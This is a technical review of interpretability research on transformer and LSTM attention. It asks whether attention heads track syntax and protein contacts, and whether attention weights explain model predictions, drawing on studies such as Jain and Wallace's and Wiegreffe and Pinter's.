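The particle result is weak evidence, even though it looks best, because picking the word at a fixed offset gets 91.4%. The 47-point gap for direct objects is far more convincing. Clark and colleagues do not mention choosing heads on a separate set of sentences, but luck could not produce a gap that large in a large corpus. For noun compounds, the best of 144 heads was no better than always picking the next word.

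They also tested coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, which is harder because the two expressions are often far apart and position helps less. For each mention of a person or thing, they checked whether a head attended most to an earlier mention of it. One head was right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for picking the nearest other mention, 52% for picking the nearest one with the same main word, and 69% for a rule-based system that also checked number and gender. The head did well on ordinary nouns (58%, against 40% for matching the main word), perhaps because it could match synonyms.

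No single head covered grammar as a whole. Across all relations, the best head found 34.5% of parents, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. Clark and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that gives each head a fixed weight in each direction and adds up the results. It found 61% of parents. Letting the weights also depend on the two words involved raised this to 77%. A classifier given the words and the distance between them, but no attention, reached 58%, so some of the 77% may come from the words rather than from attention. Still, the comparison shows that BERT's attention as a whole contains much more grammatical information than any one head does.

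### Can one head parse a sentence?

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on a larger BERT with 384 heads and added a control, a copy of the model with random weights. They selected its best heads in the same way, so its accuracy shows roughly how much selection can produce without training. For direct objects, the trained model's best head scored 86.4%, the fixed offset 40.5% and the random model 12.9%. For adjectives, the figures were 84.0%, 78.7% and 11.1%. The random model is thus a weak baseline, and a head that beats it may still be tracking only position.

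Small samples can make results for rare relations unreliable. Htut and colleagues report that further training on a task about sentence meaning improved the match for long-distance relations between clauses. For one of these, the clausal subject (as in "what she said surprised me"), accuracy rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. But all seven percentages they report for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the test set probably had only 27 examples of it, and the improvement amounts to four of them. The random model scored 22.2% on this relation, its highest score for any relation.

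Htut and colleagues tested whether a single head could parse whole sentences. They treated its weights as links between words and computed the tree with the largest total weight that connects all the words. The result was only slightly better than a chain in which each word links to the next, even though the method, unlike the chain, was given the correct root word from the annotation. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads for some relations but no generalist head.

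They also tested RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained more and does better on many language tasks. Its best heads matched the annotations less well than BERT's, scoring 69.3% for direct objects and 74.4% for determiners (BERT scored 96.3% for determiners). A best-head score is therefore a poor measure of how much grammar a model has learned. RoBERTa may spread the same information over several heads, or hold it in its internal vectors, which this test does not measure.

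### Specialised heads in translation

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) asked whether the heads that match grammar also matter for translation. They studied the 48 encoder heads of transformers that translate from English, and compared the attention weights with an automatic parser's output. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than that of always choosing the token at the best fixed offset.

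In an English-to-Russian model trained on news and similar text, the best head found a verb's object 78% of the time, against 41% for the fixed offset. The best accuracy for subjects was 45%, against 35% for the fixed offset. In a model trained on film subtitles, the figures for subjects were 77% and 45%. Voita and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the subtitles' many first- and second-person subjects, which affect the form of the Russian verb. If so, the relations that a head tracks depend on which relations help with the training task. Other heads attended to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, and one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

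To find out which heads the model needs, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0).$$

Here $P(g_i \neq 0)$ is the probability that the gate is open, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Almost all gates ended up either fully open or fully closed, so closing a gate effectively removes its head. The researchers kept the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed heads.

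Closing the gates on 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. In the subtitle model, closing 44 lowered it by 0.25. The positional and syntactic heads were removed last, and a model with 17 heads left still had every function that Voita and colleagues had identified. This is better evidence that the model uses the syntactic heads than a match with grammar alone, because the heads that matched grammar also remained after pruning.

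The original model may still have used the other 38 heads. The encoder continued to train while the gates closed, and functions moved between heads. For example, some positional heads began to track grammar as well. Models trained from scratch with the same small number of heads translated worse than the pruned ones, so the extra heads seem to help during training.

### Patterns without visible grammar

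Studies of the best heads don't show what the other heads do. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted BERT's attention patterns into five types by shape. Vertical stripes show attention to separator tokens, and diagonals show attention to neighbouring words. A third type combines these two, and a fourth has blocks where words attend broadly within their own sentence. The fifth type, "heterogeneous", covers everything else. The researchers labelled about 400 patterns by hand and trained an image classifier to label the rest.

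Only the heterogeneous patterns seemed likely to reflect grammar or meaning beyond adjacency. Their share ranged from 32% in a model trained to recognise paraphrases to 61% in one trained to recognise duplicate questions. Kovaleva and colleagues call these figures upper bounds, since a pattern can be irregular without reflecting anything linguistic. Sorting patterns by shape can also miss grammar, because English words often stand next to the words they depend on grammatically. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to subjects, the candidates had diagonal patterns. Shape alone can't show whether such a head tracks the subject or just the previous word.

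Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for relations of meaning, using FrameNet, a database that marks the participants in an event or state. In "he was becoming agitated", for example, "he" is the person who feels the emotion that "agitated" names. Using 473 short sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart, they picked out two of BERT's 144 heads, which gave the linked pairs average weights of about 0.2. They note that both heads were above the 99th percentile, but the top two of 144 heads always are. The evidence is weak without a positional baseline, and they call it limited.

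They then disabled each of these heads by giving every token an equal weight. Accuracy did not fall on any of the seven tasks tested. For every task, disabling certain other heads raised accuracy, by up to 1.2 points for a single head.

*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) casts further doubt on the idea that heads survive pruning in BERT because they track grammar. Whether a head survived had almost no correlation (0.015) with whether its attention pattern was heterogeneous, the type that might track grammar. These results partly agree with those of Voita and colleagues, as many of the surviving heads in both studies attend to neighbouring words. However, the heads that might track grammar survived in Voita and colleagues' translation models but had no clear advantage in BERT.

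### Contacts in proteins

The strongest match between attention and a known relation comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with one letter for each of the 20 common types of residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which brings together residues that are far apart in the string. Two residues are in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms (less than a millionth of a millimetre) of each other in the folded protein. Protein language models learn from the strings alone, usually by filling in hidden letters.

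Tracking contacts can still help the model predict residues. If a mutation changes one of two touching residues, the protein may keep its shape only if the other changes too. The two therefore vary together across related proteins, so each helps to predict the other.

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) examined five such models on 5,000 proteins. For each head, they took all weights above 0.3 and computed what share linked residues in contact, counting only contacts between residues at least six positions apart. The best heads reached between 44.5% and 63.2%, depending on the model, although only 1.3% of all pairs are in contact. They corrected their significance tests for the number of heads and compared the results with randomly shuffled attention weights. These controls account for picking the best of many heads better than most of the work on grammar did.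 The 1.3% baseline is easy to beat, though, because nearby residues touch more often than distant ones.

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, tested distant contacts separately and predicted them from all the heads together. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 660 heads. For each head, they first add the weights in the two directions. They then subtract the amount a pair would get merely because its two residues have large weights with everything, a step known as average product correction. The corrected weights $a_{ij}^{h}$ go into a logistic regression:

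$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ touch}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta_0 - \sum_h \beta_h a_{ij}^{h}\right)}.$$

The regression learns one number $\beta_h$ per head and uses the same numbers for every pair in every protein. A penalty pushes most of them to zero, leaving 102 heads with non-zero values. Rao and colleagues fitted the numbers on 20 proteins with known structures and tested them on 14,842 others.

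For a protein of length $L$, they took the $L$ most confident predictions among residues at least 24 positions apart and counted how many were real contacts. They compared the results with those from Gremlin, a leading statistical method that detects positions that vary together across related proteins.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, with the sequences ESM-1b was trained on | 31.3% |
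| Gremlin, with larger and better sets of relatives | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, plain average of the ten best heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on Gremlin's predictions | 39.9% |

The regression is unlikely to have learned the contacts itself. In the table, a plain average of ten heads does nearly as well, and so does a regression fitted without any real structures. ESM-1b beats Gremlin by a modest margin and was ahead on 55% of the proteins, but it receives only one sequence, whereas Gremlin needs a set of relatives for each protein.

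Contacts are also a better standard of comparison than grammar. Grammatical annotation depends on which of several competing conventions the annotators choose. For example, one of BERT's heads linked possessive "'s" to the noun after it, while the annotation linked it to the word before. Clark and colleagues counted the head's link as correct, which is reasonable but involves judgement. Laboratories measure contacts without relying on language models or intuition. The distance requirement excludes the simplest positional rules, and thousands of protein structures are known, so it is easy to choose heads using some proteins and test them on others.

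Even so, some apparent errors come from gaps in the reference data. Rao and colleagues examined one protein whose predicted contacts seemed far from any real contact. The protein forms pairs, and the contacts predicted from the attention weights were between the two copies, which a map of a single copy leaves out.

### Tests on newer models

Researchers still use the regression. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), for example, fits it on 20 proteins to measure what a model has learned about structure. Other recent work has checked what the high scores mean.

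Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, dropped the regression and instead ranked heads on ten proteins and averaged the ten best heads. In ESM-2, a successor to ESM-1b, this beat a much slower method that mutates every residue and observes how the model's predictions change. But on 29 proteins that were newer than the model and unlike its training data, only 46% of the top predictions were correct. Both methods did 30 to 36 points worse on these proteins than on an older benchmark. The new proteins may be harder, so the drop is an upper limit on how much the models gained from having seen similar proteins in training.

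The signal was also much weaker in the two left-to-right models Thorstenson tested. In the larger one, the best head reached 19%, compared with 68% in ESM-2 on the same benchmark. These models also differ from ESM-2 in other ways, so processing text from left to right may not be the cause. The result is still a reason not to assume that findings from BERT hold for today's language models, most of which generate text from left to right.

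The test has to change slightly for left-to-right models, because only the later of two words can attend to the earlier. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) applies it to GPT-2 and Pythia by taking the strongest link to or from each word and choosing the best head for each relation.

Current language models may handle some grammar largely outside attention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the units that respond most to various grammatical phenomena. For agreement, such as between "the dogs" and "are", most of these units were in the feed-forward layers. Attention units responded more to dependencies that often span longer distances, such as the link between "herself" and the person it refers to. A head-by-head search could therefore find little sign of agreement even in a model that handles it well.

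Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested how protein models predict contacts. They renamed the amino acids throughout a family of proteins, as in a substitution cipher. This doesn't change which positions vary together, so classical methods predict the same contacts as before. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original predictions on average when all 20 letters changed at random, and 65.5% when letters changed only within groups of chemically similar amino acids. Batra and Keluskar obtained most of these predictions by mutating residues, but ESM-2's built-in contact predictor, a regression over attention weights, failed in the same way.

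Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contact predictions do not prove that a model computes contacts from co-variation, the way classical methods do. That seems right, but the failure of ESM-2 is unsurprising. It takes one sequence at a time as input, so anything it has learned about co-variation comes from training on the original letters and shouldn't be expected to carry over to renamed ones. Their result for MSA Transformer is stronger evidence. Its input is the whole family of renamed proteins, which contains all the information a classical method needs, yet it kept only 14.7% of its predictions.

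### From a match to a use

When a head's weights match a relation much better than position and selection can explain, the attention pattern contains information about that relation, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Clark and colleagues, who wanted to know what BERT had learned, accepted this limit and considered a syntactic head an important finding "even if that head is not always used" for a given task. Vig and colleagues likewise describe their analyses as "purely associative".

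One way to connect an attention pattern to its use is to find the influential heads first and then look at their weights. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) replaces heads' activity with activity from another sentence to find those that affect how a language model chooses between singular and plural pronouns. In two of these heads, the last token attends mostly to both people when the sentence needs a plural pronoun, and to one of them when it needs a singular. Because the heads were selected for their effect on the pronoun and not for their attention pattern, this match is a clue to what they do.

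Attention weights can also show which tokens a model relies on even when those tokens match the expected relation poorly. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that learned to fold proteins and answer questions about them. When the model answers a question about an enzyme's function, it tends to attend to residues that the enzyme needs to work. However, its attention distinguishes the annotated active sites from other residues only about as well as a residue's depth inside the folded protein does. In tests on 369 enzymes, erasing the model's stored information about the residues with the most attention changed its answers much more than erasing its information about the active sites.

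## Do large attention weights mark the words that decided an output?

The importance claim, that the tokens with the largest weights decided the output, needs its own tests. By 2019, many researchers relied on it in their papers, shading the heavily weighted words in a text and offering the shading as the reason for the model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the claim and concluded that attention weights largely fail as explanations. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran different tests and found the weights to be a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted part of this evidence and rejected the rest.

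### The models in the dispute

The three papers mostly studied recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer near the end, not transformers. The main model of Jain and Wallace turns each word into a vector and passes the vectors through a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, once forwards and once backwards. This produces a vector $h_i$ for each position, called a hidden state. The attention layer computes its weights from these hidden states, usually with the additive score of Bahdanau and colleagues. The prediction depends on the weighted sum:

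$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta^{\top} \sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability, for example that a film review is positive.

Such a model has one row of weights per text, so nobody has to choose among layers and heads. But each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on "waste" applies to the hidden state at that position, not to the word alone.

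Jain and Wallace used ten English datasets. Two contain film reviews, which are full-length in IMDB (179 tokens on average) and single sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). In three others, the model has to identify the topic of a news story (AG News), whether a message is about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups), or whether a tweet reports a drug's side effects. Two use hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 tokens, from which the model has to recognise diabetes or tell acute from chronic anaemia. The rest involve answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

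### Agreement with other measures of importance

If attention weights measure importance, they should roughly agree with other measures of it. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients and leave-one-out scores. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a tiny change in a word's input, and they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. For the leave-one-out scores, they deleted a word, ran the model again and measured how far the prediction moved.

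They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of tokens in a text and checks whether two measures put the pair in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. Some of the averages (a range covers the different classes):

| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, model without recurrence |
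|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

On IMDB, attention weights and gradients ranked about two thirds of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give half. On 20 Newsgroups, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

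The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its attention agreed much better with the gradient, and the reason is partly arithmetic. With the weights fixed, the gradient for word $t$ is proportional to

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \, \theta^{\top} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_t}.$$

In the simpler model, word $t$ affects only its own hidden state, so the sum has a single term with $\alpha_t$ as a factor, and a word with almost no weight must have almost no gradient. In the recurrent model, a word also affects the output through the hidden states of other words, and its own weight doesn't affect those terms. Jain and Wallace likewise suspected that the problem came from computing attention over hidden states but displaying it over words. The weak correlations are therefore good evidence against reading the weights as the importance of words,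 but they don't settle whether the weights measure the importance of hidden states.

The comparison also assumes that gradients and leave-one-out are sound. Jain and Wallace do not treat either as the truth, but they found that the two usually agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, with correlations more than 0.2 higher on average. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), reports that Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods and found only slight agreement among all of them. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods is a poor test of any one method. If two methods disagree, either at least one is inaccurate or they measure different things, and the correlation can't show which.

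Kendall's $\tau$ has a further weakness in long texts. A review of 179 tokens has 15,931 pairs, and in 89% of these neither token is among the ten with the largest weights, so the score depends mostly on the order of tokens with small weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that unimportant words could add noise. They answered that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and the agreement in the simpler model, yet both were much higher. This reply is good but incomplete, because gradients and leave-one-out might both track small real effects among unimportant words, while the order of very small attention weights might be close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace also noted that attention could still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

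### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith used a test that is easier to pass. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, whatever those inputs contain. They erased an input by setting its weight to zero and scaling up the remaining weights so that they again added up to 1. Without the scaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, unlike anything the classifier was trained on. They then checked whether the model's decision changed.

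Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The main design, a hierarchical attention network, applies attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences. In this network, they tested only the second step, so each weight they tested belongs to a whole sentence. For every document, they erased the sentence with the largest weight and, separately, another sentence chosen at random.

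| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Neither erasure changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 89.6% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 87.7% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 87.1% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 84.2% |

In 7.6% to 12.2% of documents, depending on the dataset, erasing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision but erasing a random sentence did not. The reverse was much rarer. On Yahoo Answers, it happened in 1.3% of documents, compared with 8.7% for the top-weighted sentence. The ranking therefore contains real information about which sentence decided the outcome. But in most documents the model would have made the same decision without the top-weighted sentence, even though the average document had only a few sentences.

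Redundancy probably explains some of this. As Serrano and Smith point out, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Erasing any one of them doesn't change the classification, even though the decision rests on them together. A test that erases one sentence at a time therefore can't distinguish these sentences from ones the model ignored.

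They therefore also erased inputs in sequence, starting from the largest weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with two that use gradients. One gradient ranking orders the inputs by how much the probability of the model's decision would rise if each input's attention weight rose slightly. The other orders them by that gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

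The attention ranking often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between positions before the attention layer, the gradient ranking found a smaller decisive set than attention did for most test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Attention can't be the best ranking if another so often reaches the same result with fewer erasures.

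The test somewhat favours gradients. A gradient can be negative, so it can identify a sentence that counts against the decision, whereas an attention weight is never negative. If a review is mostly hostile but has one warm paragraph, a model may need to give that paragraph a large weight to reach two stars instead of one. Erasing it might only lower the rating. Serrano and Smith accept that their definition of importance is strict, since the largest weights might mark what moved the model towards any possible answer, not just the one it chose.

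Under every ranking, surprisingly many weights often had to be removed before the decision changed. In several models, the typical document kept its label until almost all the weights were gone. This was most striking in the model versions with one attention layer over all the words, since those documents usually contain hundreds of tokens. A list of several hundred words explains a decision poorly, even if every word on it is needed.

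Serrano and Smith then varied how much each position could take in from the others. With a recurrent encoder, which can spread information over the whole text, many inputs had to be erased before the decision changed. With an encoder that let each word draw only on the two words on either side, far fewer erasures were needed, at least in the models that applied attention directly to words. With no mixing between positions, the number of erasures needed also fell steeply, and attention ranked the inputs about as well as the gradient did, or better. The models without mixing were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones. Together with the correlations Jain and Wallace reported, these results are strong evidence that contextual hidden states cause much of the problem.

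Later accounts sometimes overstate these results. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), for example, reports that removing low-attention tokens "sometimes caused catastrophic failures". Serrano and Smith erased attention weights, not tokens from the text, and found that erasing the largest one usually had more effect than erasing a random one.

### Moving the weights elsewhere

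The most disputed experiments changed the attention weights while keeping the text and hidden states fixed. Jain and Wallace asked whether the model's prediction would change if it attended to other positions. In their opening example, a reviewer calls a film "a waste of time". The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasises "was" instead and also produces 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the output.

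To measure changes in the prediction, they used the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. With two classes, it is simply the change in the probability of one class, so a move from 0.01 to 0.02 is a TVD of 0.01. To measure how far the weights had moved, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \beta_i \ln\frac{\beta_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \beta_i}{2}.$$

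The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 if they are identical and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if they fall on entirely different tokens. For example, changing the weights of three tokens from (0.79, 0.19, 0.02) to (0.02, 0.19, 0.79) gives a JSD of 0.47.

Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. For the review about wasted time, the median change was 0.006. In every dataset, they found many texts where one token had a large weight but shuffling the weights changed the prediction little.

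"Attention is not Explanation" then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original attention weights while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the search found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. Texts whose original attention was concentrated on one token were only slightly harder to manipulate.

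The main exception was diabetes. When the model recognised the disease, shuffling the weights changed its prediction a great deal, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in a discharge summary, when present, indicate diabetes almost with certainty, so the model has to attend to them. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling also substantially changed the model's answers to questions about CNN news stories, even though attention agreed poorly with gradients there. A model's weights can therefore do badly on one of these tests and fairly well on the other.

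Such classifiers do make some use of their attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained the same kind of model and measured how shuffling the weights changed F1 over whole test sets. F1 runs from 0 to 100% and is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. Shuffling lowered F1 by 5.0 points on SST and 3.9 on AG News, but by 13.4 on IMDB, 14.1 on 20 Newsgroups and 22.4 on anaemia. On diabetes, F1 fell to zero. Shuffling can therefore change the output only slightly for a typical text and still cause wrong answers in a sizeable minority of texts. Even so, a model that loses only 13 points on IMDB when its weights are assigned to random words can't depend heavily on particular words in most reviews. Tutek and Šnajder's explanation is that many hidden states would each produce nearly the final prediction on their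 own, so it hardly matters how the model divides its attention among them.

### Is the attention needed at all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. First, the attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts both together. Overwriting the weights by hand breaks that connection, so the model being examined is no longer the one that training produced. Second, attention may provide an explanation even if other explanations exist. They also argued that it was unsurprising that a search could find alternative weights, because it had so much freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, the output is one number, and Jain and Wallace searched separately for every review.

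The point about freedom is a valid criticism of the adversarial search, but not of random shuffling, which involves no search. The first objection applies to both experiments, so Wiegreffe and Pinter designed four tests of their own on six of the datasets.

They began with a model that gives every position the same weight throughout training. If it does as well as the ordinary model, the task doesn't need learned attention, and in their words "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The first two columns below show the two models' F1 scores. The last column shows how much scores fell when Tutek and Šnajder took models with additive attention and imposed equal weights only after training.

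| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights from the start | Points lost with equal weights after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | all |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 21.6 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 10.0 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 2.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 9.8 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 2.3 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case. This weakens some of the evidence against attention, since Jain and Wallace reported their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups. It also narrows the question to whether attention explains predictions in models and tasks where it contributes to performance.

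As a filter, though, the test has two problems. The cut-off is arbitrary, since equal weights lowered the score by 0.009 on SST, which they kept, and by 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups, which they dropped. More importantly, the test measures whether a model could learn the task without attention, but explaining a particular trained model requires knowing whether that model relies on its weights. The last column suggests that a model can rely on attention even when the task doesn't require it. On 20 Newsgroups, a model trained with equal weights does almost as well as the ordinary one, but an ordinary model loses about ten points when equal weights replace its own. The two papers use somewhat different models, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the gap is large.

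In their second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention varies without an adversary by training the same model eight times from different random starts. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a good deal on the diabetes data for patients without the disease, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients look less remarkable. This variation doesn't support attention as an explanation, though. If retraining a model moves its attention to other words without changing its answers, either the models reach the same answers in different ways or the weights don't reflect how they reach them.

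### Training a model to attend elsewhere

For a third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new model to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different positions. It minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the new model, $b$ is the original, and KL is another measure of how far two sets of weights differ. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the weights to diverge. This adversary meets their first objection, because it computes its own weights and uses the same parameters for every text.

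Such models exist. On IMDB, an adversary with an average JSD of 0.405 from the original had an F1 of 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902. At a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, the adversary's F1 was 0.905, and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.022 on average. On diabetes, the adversary matched the original's F1 of 0.775 at a JSD of 0.409, but its F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646.

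Wiegreffe and Pinter consider these results mixed. They concede that the weights are easy to manipulate, but much less so than Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text had suggested. In one IMDB example, that search put all the weight on a single arbitrary token, while the trained adversary spread large weights over several tokens.

In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), one from each side of the debate, presented two readings of the same kind of curve. If predictions quickly deteriorate as the attention weights diverge, attention is hard to manipulate, which supports it as an explanation. But if even the larger differences in prediction are small in absolute terms, and ordinary retraining also moves the weights a good deal, the curve is evidence against it. The test can't decide between these readings because nobody had set a threshold for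 "hard to manipulate" in advance.

Tutek and Šnajder ran the same test but drew only limited conclusions from it. An adversary that has to copy the original's predictions must also copy its mistakes, so it may learn the same patterns in the data and end up with similar attention. The test may therefore underestimate how common adversaries are. A large JSD also doesn't show whether the adversary has found another sensible set of words or a misleading one.

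### Lending the weights to a simpler model

The fourth test addresses that last point. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word without any context and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. If the weights pick out useful words, the simple network should do well. They compared equal weights, weights that the network learned for itself, weights from the original LSTM, and weights from an adversary trained with $\lambda = 0.001$. The F1 scores were:

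| Dataset | Equal weights | Network's own weights | Original LSTM's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped on every dataset, even more than the weights the network learned itself. The adversary's weights did much worse, except on anaemia, where they had diverged less from the original. These results are the best evidence for attention in the dispute, because they show that ordinary training tends to place attention on informative words rather than arbitrary ones.

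However, it supports a weaker claim than the importance claim, because a word can be informative about a film's reception without being what this LSTM relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the weights contain a measure of token importance that "is not model-dependent", but a faithful explanation has to depend on the model. The weights may also give the simple network some information about context, since the LSTM had processed the whole text before computing them.

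The adversary's results on SST also support Jain and Wallace's case more than Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge. With the adversary's weights, the simple network scored an F1 of 0.592, far worse than with equal weights, so the adversary must have attended to positions whose words are of little use or misleading by themselves. Yet the adversary itself scored 0.815, presumably because its hidden states at those positions contained information from the rest of the sentence. Highlighting its heavily weighted words would therefore explain its predictions badly, even though it classifies well. Ordinary training seems to avoid this, but the model's design doesn't prevent it.

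### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

These experiments reflect a disagreement about what a second set of weights proves, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace that disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if and only if it makes similar decisions, so two very different explanations of one decision can't both be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary relies more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

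Neither assumption is safe. Two models can easily reach the same answers in different ways. If an adversary attends to different words because it works differently, each model's weights could accurately explain that model's decisions, and finding the adversary would be no evidence against using attention as an explanation. The assumption about single decisions can also fail, because a decision can have more than one sufficient reason. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "a waste of time", a model could rely on either to call the review negative, so weights on "dreadful" would not make weights on "waste" a false explanation.

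If shuffling the attention weights leaves a prediction unchanged, the prediction didn't depend on the model attending to those particular positions. This rules out the usual reading of a text shaded by attention weight, "the model called this negative because it attended to 'waste'", if "because" means that the prediction would otherwise have been different. The hidden state at "waste" may still have contributed most to the sum that the model computed.

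The example of "was" is stronger evidence against reading attention weights as explanations than a choice between two negative phrases would be, because "was" doesn't make a review negative. If the model makes the same confident prediction when it attends to "was", the hidden state there must contain information from elsewhere in the review, and the hidden state at "waste" may too.

According to Jain and Wiegreffe, Jain's side replied online to a first version of these objections. It agreed that researchers should study the attention component rather than a single set of weights, but asked why they then print weights for a handful of examples. It also agreed that a decision can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which of them the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests with a trained adversary and a simple network do not answer that second question.

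Part of the dispute was about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers use it for any account that people would find plausible. Several explanations can coexist under that definition, so the question may not need an answer for some purposes. But Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that Jain and Wallace were asking what was responsible for the output, and that it is reasonable to require a single explanation in that case.

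Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, make a stronger claim, based on the philosophy of science. On the account of causation they use, to show that one thing causes another, one must be able to change the first without disturbing anything else that affects the result. They argue that attention weights don't allow this and so can't provide causal explanations of a model's behaviour, though they may provide other kinds. This conclusion seems too strong. The weights sum to 1, so nobody can change just one of them, but Jain and Wallace changed a whole row while keeping the hidden states fixed, so any change in the output was an effect of the change in weights. It is still difficult to trace that effect from the hidden states back to words.

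### Later work on the dispute

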